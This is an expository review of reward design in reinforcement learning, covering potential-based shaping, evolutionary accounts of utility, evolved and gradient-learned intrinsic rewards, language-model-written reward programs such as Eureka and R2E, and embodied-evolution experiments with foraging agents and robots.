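Engineers have often added rewards to speed up learning, with mixed results. Sorg describes a simulated bicycle whose rider received a small bonus for traveling toward a goal and no penalty for traveling away from it, and so learned to ride in circles. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports a similar problem with an internal signal of satiation that agents could refill themselves. The agents ended their episodes with their needs relieved and the task unsolved, although solving it would have brought them more reward. They did worse than agents without the signal. A modest penalty for refilling it fixed the problem.

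Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that avoids such traps. The engineer picks any function Φ, called a *potential*, that assigns a number to each state. For a move from state s to state s′, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If Φ is higher near the goal, the agent gains reward by approaching and loses it by turning back. Over H steps, the added rewards sum to

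Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^H Φ(s_H) − Φ(s_0),

because every intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. With no discounting, a cyclist who rides in a circle and returns to the starting point gains exactly nothing. With discounting, γ^H shrinks toward zero over a long life, leaving −Φ(s_0), which is the same whatever the agent does. The best policy is therefore the same as before. Ng and colleagues also proved that this is essentially the only safe form. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, any other change to the reward can make a worse policy look best in some environment.

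Because of this guarantee, shaping rewards don't help the bird that cannot see the worm. That bird already computes the best plan for its model, and the plan keeps it in the wrong corridor. A shaping reward based on what the bird observes would change the value of every long plan from its current square by the same amount, so the bird would choose the same plan. To leave the corridor, it needs a reward that changes which policy is best.

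Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a shaping reward acts like a change in starting values, and Singh and colleagues point out that learning eventually erases the effect of those values. Shaping is therefore also a poor fit for Boxes when food appears only halfway through life, because the effect of a shaping reward for opening boxes might fade before opening them becomes useful.

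A limit on planning depth alone is different, because shaping can fully compensate for it. Suppose Φ(s) is the true value of state s under the best policy. A bird that plans three steps ahead and adds Φ for the state it would reach accounts for everything that follows, so it chooses as well as a bird with unlimited depth. Sorg proves that adding the shaping reward along the way ranks plans in the same order as adding Φ at the end of each plan. A shaping reward could therefore, in principle, have solved the first worm experiment, but the engineer would need to know the true value of every state, which amounts to having already solved the problem.

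Shaping loses this power when the planner also makes errors at intermediate steps. Many planners estimate the value of an action by sampling possible futures, and a bad sample can mislead them at any step. A shaping reward adjusts a plan only according to where it starts and ends, while a general reward can also depend on the route. Sorg compared the two in the board game Othello, using the same 64 features, one for each square. When both players looked 16 moves ahead, the general reward won more games than any of the shaping rewards. It had no advantage when they looked 2 moves ahead, and at 32 moves the best results of the two did not differ significantly.

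In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) extend shaping to what an agent knows. They treat learning as a decision problem whose state includes the agent's knowledge, so a potential can reflect the value of information as well as the value of a location. In their analysis, added rewards help when they match these values and hinder exploration when they match them poorly.

### Why evolution might reward eating itself

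Economists have similarly asked why people enjoy food and sex, and not just having children, if only descendants count in evolution. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, answer that liking an act can compensate for mistakes in judging its consequences. Their "utility", a measure of how much someone likes an outcome or an act, corresponds to reward.

The agent in their model makes one decision, such as whether to eat something. It succeeds if it survives long enough to reproduce, which has probability p if it eats and q if it does not. The agent sees an imperfect signal of each probability and must use the same rule to turn both signals into estimates. Success gives it a utility of 1, and eating gives it a utility of y whether or not it succeeds. If δ is its estimate of p − q, it eats when y + δ > 0.

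The best value of y satisfies

𝔼[p − q | δ = −y] = 0.

The agent should therefore be undecided exactly when eating and not eating are equally good on average, given its estimate. If that already holds at δ = 0, the best y is zero, and the agent needs no liking for food because it can eat purely for the success that eating leads to.

In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent sees it perfectly. q is always 1/3, but the agent's signal of q is pure noise, spread evenly from 0 to 1. The agent takes both signals at face value. When it estimates the difference as t, the true difference is on average 1/6 + t/2, so when the agent thinks the two choices are equal, eating is better by 1/6 on average. The average true difference is zero at t = −1/3, so the best utility for eating is y = 1/3. This bonus raises the agent's chance of success from 50% to about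 52.5%. An agent that knew the true value of q would succeed about 55.6% of the time, so the bonus makes up a little under half of the loss from the bad information.

The best utility for an act depends on how the agent misjudges that act when close to undecided, because only then can the utility change the agent's choice. The best utility therefore does not measure how good the act is. If people like sex and understand that courtship leads to it, evolution has no need to make courtship enjoyable as well. Evolution may even do best to encourage an act that the agent overrates on average, provided that the agent underrates it in close cases.

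Samuelson and Swinkels argue that it is much harder for evolution to improve an agent's beliefs than to change what it likes. Selection can favor people who like carrots a little more, even if the reasons carrots are good for them are complicated. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects would require far more trial and error. Even the best single rule for interpreting signals would still lead to mistakes, because different situations call for different rules.

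These mistakes can also make it useful for utility to depend on what else is available. Suppose people judge the dangers of a hunting trip fairly well but are too ready to believe that food will stay plentiful. A strong liking for steak would make them eat when they should, but it would also make them go on hunts that they rightly consider too dangerous. If they instead like steak moderately and dislike leaving one in front of them uneaten, they can avoid those hunts and still eat when they should. This combination also produces temptation, which Samuelson and Swinkels therefore regard as useful and not necessarily an evolutionary error.

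Their agent makes a single choice and does not learn from reward, so it is limited by faulty judgment rather than by a short life or shallow planning. They also mention a complementary argument by the economist Arthur Robson that is closer to reinforcement learning. Robson argues that an individual has too few descendants to learn from them which foods are good, whereas a liking for certain nutrients gives it much more frequent feedback.

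The grid searches for Hungry-Thirsty and Boxes left open whether a series of small mutations could reach the best reward function. Under the model's assumptions it can, because fitness rises steadily toward the best y and falls steadily beyond it. This requires that an agent's fitness not depend on what other agents do.

### The cost of finding the reward

In the worm experiments, Sorg and colleagues did not count the computing time needed to find the best reward. They simulated many lives to find their weights, and an engineer could have used the same computing time for deeper planning. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, therefore distinguish two claims. *Weak mitigation* means that some reward function leads a given agent to higher fitness than the fitness-based one does, however much computation it takes to find. *Strong mitigation* means that, with a fixed amount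 of computation, an agent does better by using part of it to search for a reward than by using all of it to plan with the fitness-based reward.

The agent built to test for strong mitigation has two nested parts, a critic and an actor. At each step the critic observes the world, the actor's state and the latest fitness-based reward, then chooses a reward function for the actor. The actor pursues whatever reward it is given, while the critic learns which reward functions lead to high fitness. Some critics tried reward functions from a fixed list, keeping each for a while to see how well the actor did. Others gradually adjusted the reward function's weights with a gradient method.

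One test used another foraging world, a five-by-three grid with three corridors. Each corridor ended in food worth 0.01 that never ran out. One corridor's end also had food worth 1, which moved to another corridor when the agent ate it. The critic could reward the actor for visiting states it had not seen lately, for trying actions it had rarely taken, and for being near the valuable food. Bratman and colleagues varied the actor's planning depth from 3 to 11 and measured the computing time for each decision, including the critic's share.

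Over lives of 20,000 steps, the nested agent did better than the ordinary planner when each had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. Its critic used some of that time, so its actor could not plan as deeply, but the better reward more than made up for this. With more time, the ordinary planner did better, and at depth 11 it acted optimally. In this world, strong mitigation depended on having little time per decision.

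The result also held in Othello, where each agent played 12 trials of 30,000 games against a fixed opponent. Adding a critic nearly doubled the time per decision with the largest search tested, but nested agents with smaller searches still beat ordinary planners that took the same amount of time.

The critic can also be too limited. In a task where a taxi had to pick up and deliver passengers, a critic that looked for one reward function throughout did poorly. A critic that chose a reward function for each situation, in effect setting subgoals, beat the ordinary planner when decisions had to take less than about 4 milliseconds. But when the actor also had to learn how its world worked, this critic did not do well either. Bratman and colleagues suggest that the critic was misled because the actor kept changing its behavior as it learned.

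Unlike the nested agent, an animal that inherits its reward function does not have to search for one during its own life. Bratman and colleagues note that a search requiring a lot of computation can still be worthwhile if the agent uses the result for long enough. In evolution, many generations use the result, and the burden of the search falls largely on individuals with worse reward functions, which leave fewer descendants. Weak mitigation is therefore enough to give the carrier of a better reward function an advantage, but it does not guarantee that mutation and selection will ever produce such a function.

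## How reward functions have been evolved or learned for a single agent

A grid search like the ones for Hungry-Thirsty and Boxes is practical only when a reward function consists of a few numbers. The Boxes reward had seven, and the search still had to simulate many lifetimes for each of 54,000 candidates. Barto and colleagues made the reward ignore the agent's position to keep the search manageable. If the reward could differ between the 36 squares, the seven numbers would become 252, and trying only five values for each would require testing about 10^176 reward functions.

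Researchers have since evolved reward functions, optimized them with gradients, and used language models to write them. All of these methods search for an optimal reward with less computation than earlier methods. They differ in whether new reward functions descend from earlier ones and whether the agent must receive its fitness as a signal during its lifetime.

### Breeding reward programs

A reward function can be a short program that takes in what the agent senses and returns a number. For example, a program that starts at −0.01 and subtracts 0.04 when the agent is thirsty reproduces the hungry row of the winning Hungry-Thirsty table. *Genetic programming* searches for such programs by repeatedly scoring a population of them, discarding the worse ones and copying the better ones with random changes.

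*Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) evolved reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty using PushGP, a system that can in principle search over every computable function. Niekum scored each reward function by the fitness of agents that learned from it, across worlds with food and water in different corners.

When the programs could use only hunger and thirst, the same inputs as in the grid search, evolution found a reward function that beat the best one from the grid search. It could be more finely tuned because its values did not have to lie on a grid. Niekum then added the agent's two coordinates as inputs. Progress was slower until about the tenth generation, but the final function was slightly better. Adding two or four random numbers unrelated to the task slowed evolution relatively little. An experimenter therefore doesn't need to know in advance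 exactly which features matter, as long as the useful ones are among the inputs.

Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, suggest that the method might be particularly useful across a range of environments, in changing environments and for agents with short lives. According to the notes in W. Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming, the gain was statistically significant but slight when the world stayed the same, and larger when the world changed or the agents had short lives. One would expect this if the reward helps mainly by making up for a lack of time to learn.

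Unlike the candidates on a grid, these programs descend from earlier ones, so a program can be an adaptation in the broad sense, present because earlier versions of it led their agents to eat more. The results also show that a line of descent can reach reward functions at least as good as the best one on the grid. But a single change to a program can alter several reward values at once, so the results don't show that a series of small changes to individual values would reach equally good reward functions.

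### Evolving the learner along with its reward

The best reward depends on the learner, so a search can vary both. *Co-evolution of shaping rewards and meta-parameters in reinforcement learning* (Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, 2008) evolved shaping rewards together with settings such as the learning rate, the discount factor and the *temperature*. The temperature controls how often an agent tries actions other than the one with the highest value.

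One of their tests was the mountain-car task, in which a car with a weak engine has to back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. The best evolved combination improved early performance more than tenfold and led to a reliable policy more than 60 times as fast. They also evolved rewards and settings for a simulated foraging task and transferred them to a real rat-like robot that collects battery packs. The robot learned about as well as the simulated one.

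Evolution soon lowered the temperature until the agents almost always took the action with the highest value. The shaping rewards already guided them well, so random exploration added little. A low temperature might have worked poorly without those rewards, so it is hard to judge the evolved reward or the evolved temperature separately.

This search also had a narrower range than Niekum's, because no shaping reward could have driven the bird with the misleading model out of the wrong corridor.

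### A tournament of rewards in Pong

*Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang, 2021) proposes mutating the reward at every time step, so that nobody would have to choose features for it. The paper does not test this version. Its search space would be enormous, since a sequence of 1,000 rewards, each 0 or 1, can take 2^1,000 (about 10^301) forms.

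Muszyński and colleagues searched a much smaller space of reward functions in their experiment with the video game Pong. In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the ball passes the other paddle. The reward depended only on whether the ball was behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles or behind the agent's own paddle. Each region had a reward of 0 or 1, so there were eight possible reward functions, which they write as three digits. For example, 100 rewards the agent only while the ball is behind the opponent's paddle.

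The agents learned from the pixels on the screen, using a version of Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. The search used three separate fitness measures: points won, points lost and how long each point lasted, which the paper calls cooperation. It started with three random reward functions. After every million steps of training, it tested each agent for 100,000 steps, dropped the worst reward function for each goal and added two untried ones. This continued until one was left for each goal. The final reward functions were 100 for winning, 000 for losing and 110 for cooperation.

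Muszyński and colleagues also trained agents with all eight functions for nine million steps without dropping any. These are some of the averages per test:

| Reward function | Points won | Points lost | Steps per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 337 | 495 | 122 |
| 110 | 180 | 370 | 187 |
| 010 | 86 | 466 | 187 |
| 001 | 10 | 1,349 | 74 |
| 000 | 0 | 1,342 | 75 |
| Random play | 64 | 981 | 96 |

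An engineer who wanted long rallies would probably choose 010, which rewards the agent for keeping the ball between the paddles. The less obvious 110 did equally well and also won twice as many points.

The reward function that survived selection for losing, 000, gives no reward, so its agent had nothing to learn from. In the runs without elimination, four other functions lost slightly more points at the last checkpoint. An agent that plays badly for any reason will lose at Pong, so the survival of 000 does not mean it was special.

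Dropping candidates early saves computing time but also favors rewards that work quickly. The usual reward for Pong is 1 at the moment the agent scores. The agent trained with it won slightly more points on average than the one trained with a reward of 100 (361 against 337), but after three million steps it was stuck at the bottom of the screen and won no points. Muszyński and colleagues calculate that their tournament would have eliminated the usual reward before the final round 39% of the time.

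### Following the slope of fitness

Most random changes to a good reward function make it worse. A gradient shows which way to change each of the function's parameters, but it is hard to calculate because the reward affects fitness only through the agent's behavior.

In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis solved this for agents that plan, like the bird looking for worms. If the bird's model and planning depth stay fixed, its reward function determines its behavior. The reward function's weights, θ, are therefore also parameters of the bird's policy, so existing methods for improving policies can improve them.

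The bird in this version chooses action a with probability

μ(a) = e^{τQ(a)} / Σ_b e^{τQ(b)},

so an action with a higher planned value Q is more likely, and a larger τ makes the preference stronger. A small change in θ changes the planned values, which change these probabilities. The first of these effects follows a recursion much like planning itself:

∇_θ Q_d(o, a) = ∇_θ R(o, a) + γ Σ_o′ T(o′ | o, a) ∇_θ Q_{d−1}(o′, b\*).

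Here R is the reward function, o is what the bird observes, T is its model and b\* is the best action after o′. The bird can calculate this gradient while it plans. It also keeps a fading record, z, of how its recent choices depended on θ, and after each step it makes two updates:

z ← βz + ∇_θ μ(a) / μ(a)

θ ← θ + α r z.

In these updates, r is the fitness-based reward, β sets how quickly the record fades, and α sets the size of the change. When the bird eats a worm, θ moves in the direction that would have made its recent actions more likely. The computation grows linearly with the number of weights. Under some technical assumptions, θ settles at a point that is typically a local optimum, where no small change would improve it.

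Sorg and colleagues started each bird with the fitness-based reward and let it adjust that reward over 5,000 steps. For every planning depth below 6, these birds did better than ones with a fixed reward. At depth 6 there was no gain, because the bird could already plan a route to any worm. (The earlier experiments put this point at depth 8, but the two planners count steps differently.)

They also gave some birds a false model with no walls between the corridors. In theory, a reward function can fully correct for any such model. Suppose C(o, a) is a set of scores that would lead to the right actions. If

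R(o, a) = C(o, a) − γ Σ_o′ T(o′ | o, a) max_b C(o′, b),

then unlimited planning with the false model yields exactly those scores. In practice, the birds did eventually learn to behave optimally at every depth, but the false model slowed them down by a factor of more than 10. Deeper planning made this worse, and the birds that did not plan at all learned fastest. A reward function learned this way may mostly describe the mistakes in a planner.

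Unlike evolution, this method changes the reward function during the agent's life, and it requires the agent to receive fitness as a signal. An animal can keep track of the food it finds, but not of how many descendants it will eventually have. At depth 0, the planner ignores its model and picks actions by their immediate reward. The reward function is then the same as the policy, and the method becomes an ordinary way of learning a policy.

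Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, kept the reward function fixed during each life and adjusted it afterward. Their agent learned with SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning. To adjust the reward function, a program worked backward from the last step of the life to the first, calculating how each reward had changed the agent's values, how those values had changed its actions and how those actions had changed its fitness. In Hungry-Thirsty, the method started from random negative rewards and reached a function almost as good as the best one found by grid search. This needed more than 100 lives, which ran in minutes.

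However, Dabney and Barto found many local optima in Hungry-Thirsty. When an agent never ate, they also had no gradient to follow, so they had to change its reward function partly at random. Small mutations could likewise leave a lineage stuck at a local optimum, or unable to improve at all if every nearby reward function leads to starvation.

In a simpler world with three rooms and one goal, they also tried using the true value of each state as its reward. This did even worse than random negative rewards, although a value function already shows which squares lie on the way to the goal. The agent apparently kept collecting reward in a loop of high-value squares without reaching the goal, much like the cyclist riding in circles. A good learned value is therefore not necessarily a good reward to inherit.

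### Looking one learning step ahead

When an agent learns its policy, a change in the reward function alters the policy gradually, over many updates. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, by Zheng, Oh and Singh, presents a method that accounts for the effect on only the next update. The agent has one neural network for its policy, with parameters θ, and another for an intrinsic reward, r_η, with parameters η. The measure of success is the sum of the task's own rewards, such as changes in a game's score.

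Let G_task be the discounted sum of task rewards after an action, and let G_both be the same sum with λ times the intrinsic reward added at each step. The policy network learns from both kinds of reward:

θ′ = θ + α G_both ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s).

The gradient on the right is the direction that makes action a more likely in state s, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat actions followed by a large total reward.

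The reward network then changes in whatever direction would have made this new policy earn more task reward, J_task:

η′ = η + β ∇_η J_task.

The intrinsic reward does not count toward J_task, but it has affected θ′, and θ′ affects J_task. By the chain rule,

∇_η J_task = ∇_θ′ J_task · ∇_η θ′.

For an action at step t, the two factors are

∇_θ′ J_task ≈ G_task ∇_θ′ π_θ′(a_t | s_t) / π_θ(a_t | s_t)

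∇_η θ′ = α λ Σ_{i≥t} γ^{i−t} ∇_η r_η(s_i, a_i) ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t).

The division in the first expression lets the method evaluate the new policy using the old policy's episode, without a separate run.

Suppose an agent can either open a box or wait, and its single policy parameter, θ = 0, makes the two equally likely. It opens the box and gets a task reward of 1. Let the intrinsic reward for opening be η = 0, with α = 0.1 and λ = 1. The gradient of the log-probability of opening with respect to θ is 0.5, so θ rises to θ′ = 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05. A slightly larger η would have raised θ′ by 0.05 times the increase in η. A small increase in θ′ raises the expected task reward by about 0.5 times as much. The product of 0.05 and 0.5 is 0.025, so η goes up by 0.025β. If opening the box had given a task reward of −1, η would have gone down by the same amount.

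When a task has only one decision, the intrinsic reward just copies the task reward. In a longer task, the network can learn to give a reward soon after a useful action, even if the score doesn't change until much later.

Zheng, Oh and Singh added this method to a standard learner, A2C, and compared the two on 15 Atari video games over 50 million steps. The version with intrinsic rewards scored higher on all 15, and by more than 10% on nine of them, measured on a scale set by human scores. It also scored higher on 13 games than a learner with a small constant bonus for staying alive. But for each game they plotted the best result from up to 24 settings of the new method, while A2C kept its default settings, so some of the advantage may come from this extra tuning.

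They also tested the method on five simulated robots without tuning it for each one. The robots received the task reward only every 20 steps, in one lump. Adding intrinsic rewards improved learning for four robots and made it worse for the fifth, the four-legged Ant. When the policy learned only from the intrinsic reward, it did about as well as with both rewards on three robots, worse on one and better on one. A policy can therefore learn complicated movements without learning directly from the task reward, although the reward network still needs that reward.

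Because the method accounts for only the next update, it has trouble rewarding behavior whose benefits come much later. For example, exploring a room might bring no reward today but help the agent find food for the rest of its life.

### Learning a reward for a whole lifetime

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, therefore judged a reward function by the total task reward over a lifetime of many episodes:

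J(η) = 𝔼_{θ_0, 𝒯} 𝔼 [Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} γ^t r_{t+1}].

The outer average covers random starting policies θ_0 and tasks 𝒯. As in the earlier experiments, only the reward function carries over from one life to the next.

The reward function is a neural network with a memory, which takes in everything the agent has observed, done and received so far in its life. A life can contain thousands of policy updates, too many to calculate the gradient through, so Zheng and colleagues calculated it through a limited number of updates and trained another network to estimate the task reward over the rest of the life.

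They tested this in four small grid worlds. In Empty Rooms, the agent had a life of 200 episodes in which to find an invisible goal and return to it. The goal stayed in one place during each life but moved between lives. The network learned to reward the agent for visiting new places until it found the goal, and then for going straight to it. Two standard curiosity rewards kept encouraging exploration after the agent had found the goal. One was based on how rarely the agent had visited a state, and the other on how badly it predicted events.

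Another world had three objects whose values changed between lives. Object A could be worth anything from −1 to 1, B from −0.5 to 0 and C from 0 to 0.5. The learned reward discouraged the agent from touching B and encouraged it to try A and C once each, then return to whichever was better. In a harder version, the agent had to pick up a key before it could open boxes whose values varied in the same way. The key brought no task reward, and agents that learned only from the task reward never learned to open a box. The learned intrinsic reward led to nearly optimal exploration.

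In the fourth world, A and C swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before a swap, the reward network began to penalize the agent for choosing the currently better object. The agent then chose more randomly and adjusted faster when the swap came. But the swaps were regular, so this does not show that the network could prepare an agent for a change it had not encountered before.

These results complicate the idea that reward functions capture what all environments have in common and value functions capture what is particular to one. After the agent finds the goal in Empty Rooms, its reward depends on where the goal is in that life. The network stores this location in its memory, which is reset between lives. Its parameters carry over, but they contain only the general rule that there is one goal to find. When Zheng and colleagues removed the memory, performance fell in all four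 worlds.

### What a reward stores that a policy does not

If evolution can pass on a reward function, it could also pass on a policy, so that an animal would know how to behave from birth. Zheng and colleagues compared their method with two ways of passing on a policy. MAML learns a starting policy that a few updates can adapt to a new task. RL² learns a policy with a memory, which lets it adapt as it acts without changing its parameters.

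When nothing about the agent changed, RL² did better than the learned reward. The policies inherited through RL² and MAML performed well from the start of life, while agents with the learned reward had to discover how to move around. These agents eventually overtook MAML and reached about the same level as RL², but they could not make up for what they had lost early on.

The order changed when Zheng and colleagues reversed the agent's controls, so that "left" moved it right and "up" moved it down. In the world with three objects, both inherited policies did poorly because they still issued the old commands. The learned reward still worked because it rewarded outcomes, such as reaching object A, and the agent learned which commands produced them. The same reward function also helped agents with four additional diagonal moves, and Q-learners, although it had been trained with a different learning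 algorithm.

So the reward function, unlike the inherited policies, stored what was worth reaching separately from the movements needed to reach it. This could matter for animals, since offspring differ in size and strength from their parents and injuries can change how a body moves. An inherited routine might fail in such a body, while a liking for the right things would still help the animal learn.

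The comparison is limited because the inherited policies had trained only with the normal controls. If they had trained with many kinds of controls, RL² might have learned to test its controls at the start of each life. The reward function was also paired with a learner that started from scratch, and that learner adjusted to the new controls. The Q-learning result shows that a reward function can help a second kind of learner, but a reward function evolved for Q-learners might have worked better.

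Zheng and colleagues' results would favor passing on the policy rather than the reward if bodies and tasks never changed. The researchers do not argue that rewards are generally a better place to store knowledge.

### Reward programs written by language models

Genetic programming changes programs at random, and most of the results are useless. In 2023, a system called Eureka used a language model to write the reward programs instead. Given a description of the task and of what the robot can observe, the model writes a batch of programs. A simulated robot learns from each one, and the model revises the best program using the results.

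In *R2E*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that Eureka builds each batch only on the best program from the previous batch, so if a batch turns out badly, Eureka loses a better program it had already found. R2E keeps the five best programs from the whole search. In each round, the language model writes 16 new programs in three roles. The "Explorer" looks for unusual ideas, the "Guardian" cautiously repairs the current best program, and the "Evolver" combines two good programs and changes the result. The Explorer writes a smaller share of the programs as the search goes on.

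The system selects which programs survive using a score that measures success at the task, such as forward speed. The robots never receive this score while they learn, so it plays the same role as fitness. At the end, the system retests the best program with five random seeds to guard against reporting a lucky score.

Chang and colleagues compared R2E with Eureka on six simulated tasks, using Qwen3-Max as the language model for both. On the scale below, 0 is the result of rewarding only task success and 1 is the result of a reward function written by human experts. The values for each task are calculated from the scores in the paper.

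| Task | Eureka | R2E |
|---|---|---|
| Ant (four-legged running) | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Anymal (four-legged walking) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Quadcopter | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| AllegroHand | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| FrankaCabinet | 3.1 | 8.1 |
| ShadowHand | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Average | 1.5 | 2.5 |

R2E did at least as well on every task, but most of the difference in the averages comes from FrankaCabinet, where a robot arm opens a cabinet. The human reward function scored only 0.12 out of 1 on this task, so dividing by that score produces very large numbers. Without FrankaCabinet, the averages are 1.13 for Eureka and 1.36 for R2E. RF-Agent, a rival system that searches a tree of possible reward programs, averages 2.15 with the task and 1.26 without it. R2E also had the highest average success rate on eight other tasks that require two robot hands.

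Each round of R2E requires training 16 robots, which is few compared with the grid search for Boxes, even though the robots' tasks are far more complicated. Fewer are needed because the language model was trained on a great deal of code and text about robots and can start with sensible proposals.

That prior knowledge also makes it harder to tell whether selection explains what a surviving reward program contains. R2E still meets Godfrey-Smith's three conditions, none of which requires mutations to be random. But suppose the winning program includes a term that rewards a robot for keeping its body level. Selection may have kept this term because it helped earlier robots, or the language model may have written it into nearly every program from the start. In the second case, the model's training explains the term better than selection does.

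*Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution* (2024) describes a method that passes on learned behavior as well as reward functions. Each round starts with the best pair of reward function and policy from the previous round, so the robot does not have to relearn everything. This makes the search more efficient, but it selects rewards for their effect on a robot that already has some skill, and such rewards might be of little use to an untrained one. An animal's inherited rewards have to work from birth, so Zheng and colleagues' method, which starts each life with a random policy, is closer to the animal case.

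### A list of candidates

None of these methods lets the candidate reward functions affect one another's agents. Niekum's programs and those in R2E form populations in the sense that they have parents and compete for a place in the next generation, but each program gets its score from a learner that acts without the others. The gradient methods don't need a population, since they keep improving one reward function. The Pong agents face an opponent, but it has no evolved reward function.

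The experimenter also chooses the objective and applies it to every candidate in the same way. A reward function therefore scores about as well when it is common as when it is rare. This need not hold for Kanagawa and Doya's foragers, because they share a food supply.

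## Selecting rewards through birth and death

Ackley and Littman built a world where agents breed and die without a central score before Kanagawa and Doya did. Their paper, *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1991), appeared 18 years before Singh and colleagues defined the optimal reward problem.

### An inherited evaluation network

Ackley and Littman's agents live on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores that hunt them, walls, and trees in which they can hide. Each agent has two small neural networks, and Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, explain how they work together. The *evaluation network* takes in what the agent senses and returns one number for how good the situation is. The agent inherits this network and keeps it unchanged for life. The *action network* chooses which way to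 move. The agent inherits its starting weights too, but then changes them by learning. The reward for a step is the change in the evaluation,

r_t = E(x_t) − E(x_{t−1}),

where x_t is what the agent senses at step t and E is the evaluation network. If the evaluation rises, the agent becomes more likely to repeat what it just did, and if it falls, less likely. An agent whose network returns a high number when a plant is close will therefore learn to walk toward plants.

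Ackley and Littman compared five types of agent: those with both learning and evolution, those with only learning, those with only evolution, those with fixed random networks, and those that moved at random. Populations with both learning and evolution lasted longest, and learning alone did better than evolution alone. But Ackley and Littman gave no confidence intervals or significance tests, did not report the learning rates, and published no code. So Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt the world with their own settings and ran 4,000 trials of each type. A trial ended when every agent was dead, or after 2,000 steps.

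| Agents | Mean length of trial (steps) | Trials with survivors at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 479 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 347 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 | 133 |
| Random movement | 864 | 132 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 92 |

Agents that both learned and evolved lasted about 60 steps longer than agents that only learned, and agents that only evolved did worse than agents that moved at random. This is a weak test of evolution because the runs lasted only 2,000 steps, while the original work reported effects from runs of more than three million. The kind of learner mattered more than inheritance. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of soft if-then rules, agents that learned but did not evolve lasted 1,149 steps, longer than the neural agents that did both.

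Two effects in the long original runs bear on whether selection can shape an inherited reward. In the *Baldwin effect*, agents at first have to learn to approach plants, and over many generations selection builds this behavior into the inherited action network. This can lead to *shielding*. Once the inherited actions are good enough, a bad evaluation network does little harm, so selection stops removing it. A population may then carry reward functions from which its members would learn the wrong things. Kanagawa and Doya's foragers avoid shielding because each one is born with a random policy and has to learn everything from its reward.

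Singh and colleagues objected in 2009 that Ackley and Littman had evolved secondary reward functions directly. An agent in Hungry-Thirsty has to learn that the squares near the food are valuable, whereas Ackley and Littman's agents can inherit the judgment that being near a plant is good. Their evaluation network serves as the value function, so they don't learn one. Their reward is the change in evaluation from one step to the next, which has the form of a shaping reward with γ = 1 and no primary reward added. The total over a life therefore depends only on the first and last evaluations, but the agents still learn useful behavior because they respond to each change separately, not to the total.

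The objection is right about what the network does, but the network is not secondary reward in the usual sense, because no agent learned it. More importantly, a primary reward for eating leaves each agent to learn the steps toward food, whereas evolution has to find an inherited evaluation that is right about those steps as well, everywhere the agent's descendants might live.

### Robots that mate

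In *embodied evolution*, a group of robots evolves without central ranking. *Embodied Evolution of Learning Ability* (Elfwing, 2007) describes the experiment by Watson, Ficici and Pollack that introduced the method. Eight small robots had to drive toward a light, and each broadcast the four weights of its neural network to any robot nearby. The more successful robots broadcast more often and accepted other robots' weights less readily, so good weights spread from robot to robot.

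Elfwing worked with Cyber Rodents, rat-like robots 22 centimeters long that recharge from battery packs they find on the floor and exchange genes over an infrared link. The project had only four, so each robot hosted a group of virtual agents. Most of the evolution took place in a simulator. In the framework that Elfwing and colleagues published in 2011, a virtual agent can reproduce only by mating with an agent that controls a different robot, and its chance of success depends on its current energy level. The agents inherit shaping rewards for foraging and mating, settings for their learning algorithm, and a network that switches between the two behaviors.

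The thesis also compares embodied evolution with central selection, and the outcome depends on whether fitness was explicitly defined. In an early version, Elfwing defined fitness as the number of batteries an agent captured, and agents passed an estimate of it to their partners when they mated. Agents captured more batteries under central selection but mated more often under embodied evolution, where frequent mating spreads an agent's genes however fitness is defined. These agents chose among behaviors they had learned in advance, so the comparison concerns evolved behavior rather than evolved rewards. In the later version, which had evolving rewards and no explicit definition of fitness, the two methods performed about equally well, except that embodied evolution did better at the start.

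Uchibe and Doya (2008), in *Finding intrinsic rewards by embodied evolution and constrained reinforcement learning*, ran the evolution on real hardware. Three Cyber Rodents shared a six-by-five-meter field with battery packs and four obstacles. The experimenters fixed the extrinsic rewards, which covered recharging, mating and avoiding collisions. The intrinsic rewards evolved, and depended on seeing a battery pack or another robot. Each robot tried to maximize its intrinsic reward while meeting constraints set by the extrinsic ones. The robots evolved rewards that made them approach batteries and one another, and all three were foraging after about 130 minutes. Without the constraints, a robot that maximized its intrinsic reward just wandered around.

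Singh and colleagues found this arrangement technically interesting but could not see how it related to what psychologists mean by intrinsic and extrinsic. It also left less for evolution to do, because the robots already had rewards for what they needed to survive and reproduce. Evolution only had to find rewards that helped them get it.

### The rules of Kanagawa and Doya's field

Kanagawa and Doya wanted the whole reward function to evolve, including the reward for food. Their 2024 simulation applies the same rules to every forager at every step.

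The simulation first updates the forager's energy, e:

e ← e + (food eaten) − 0.00002 × (force used) − 0.001.

The last term is the energy a forager uses to stay alive. The force can reach about 113, so a forager pushing as hard as it can uses more than three times as much energy as one at rest.

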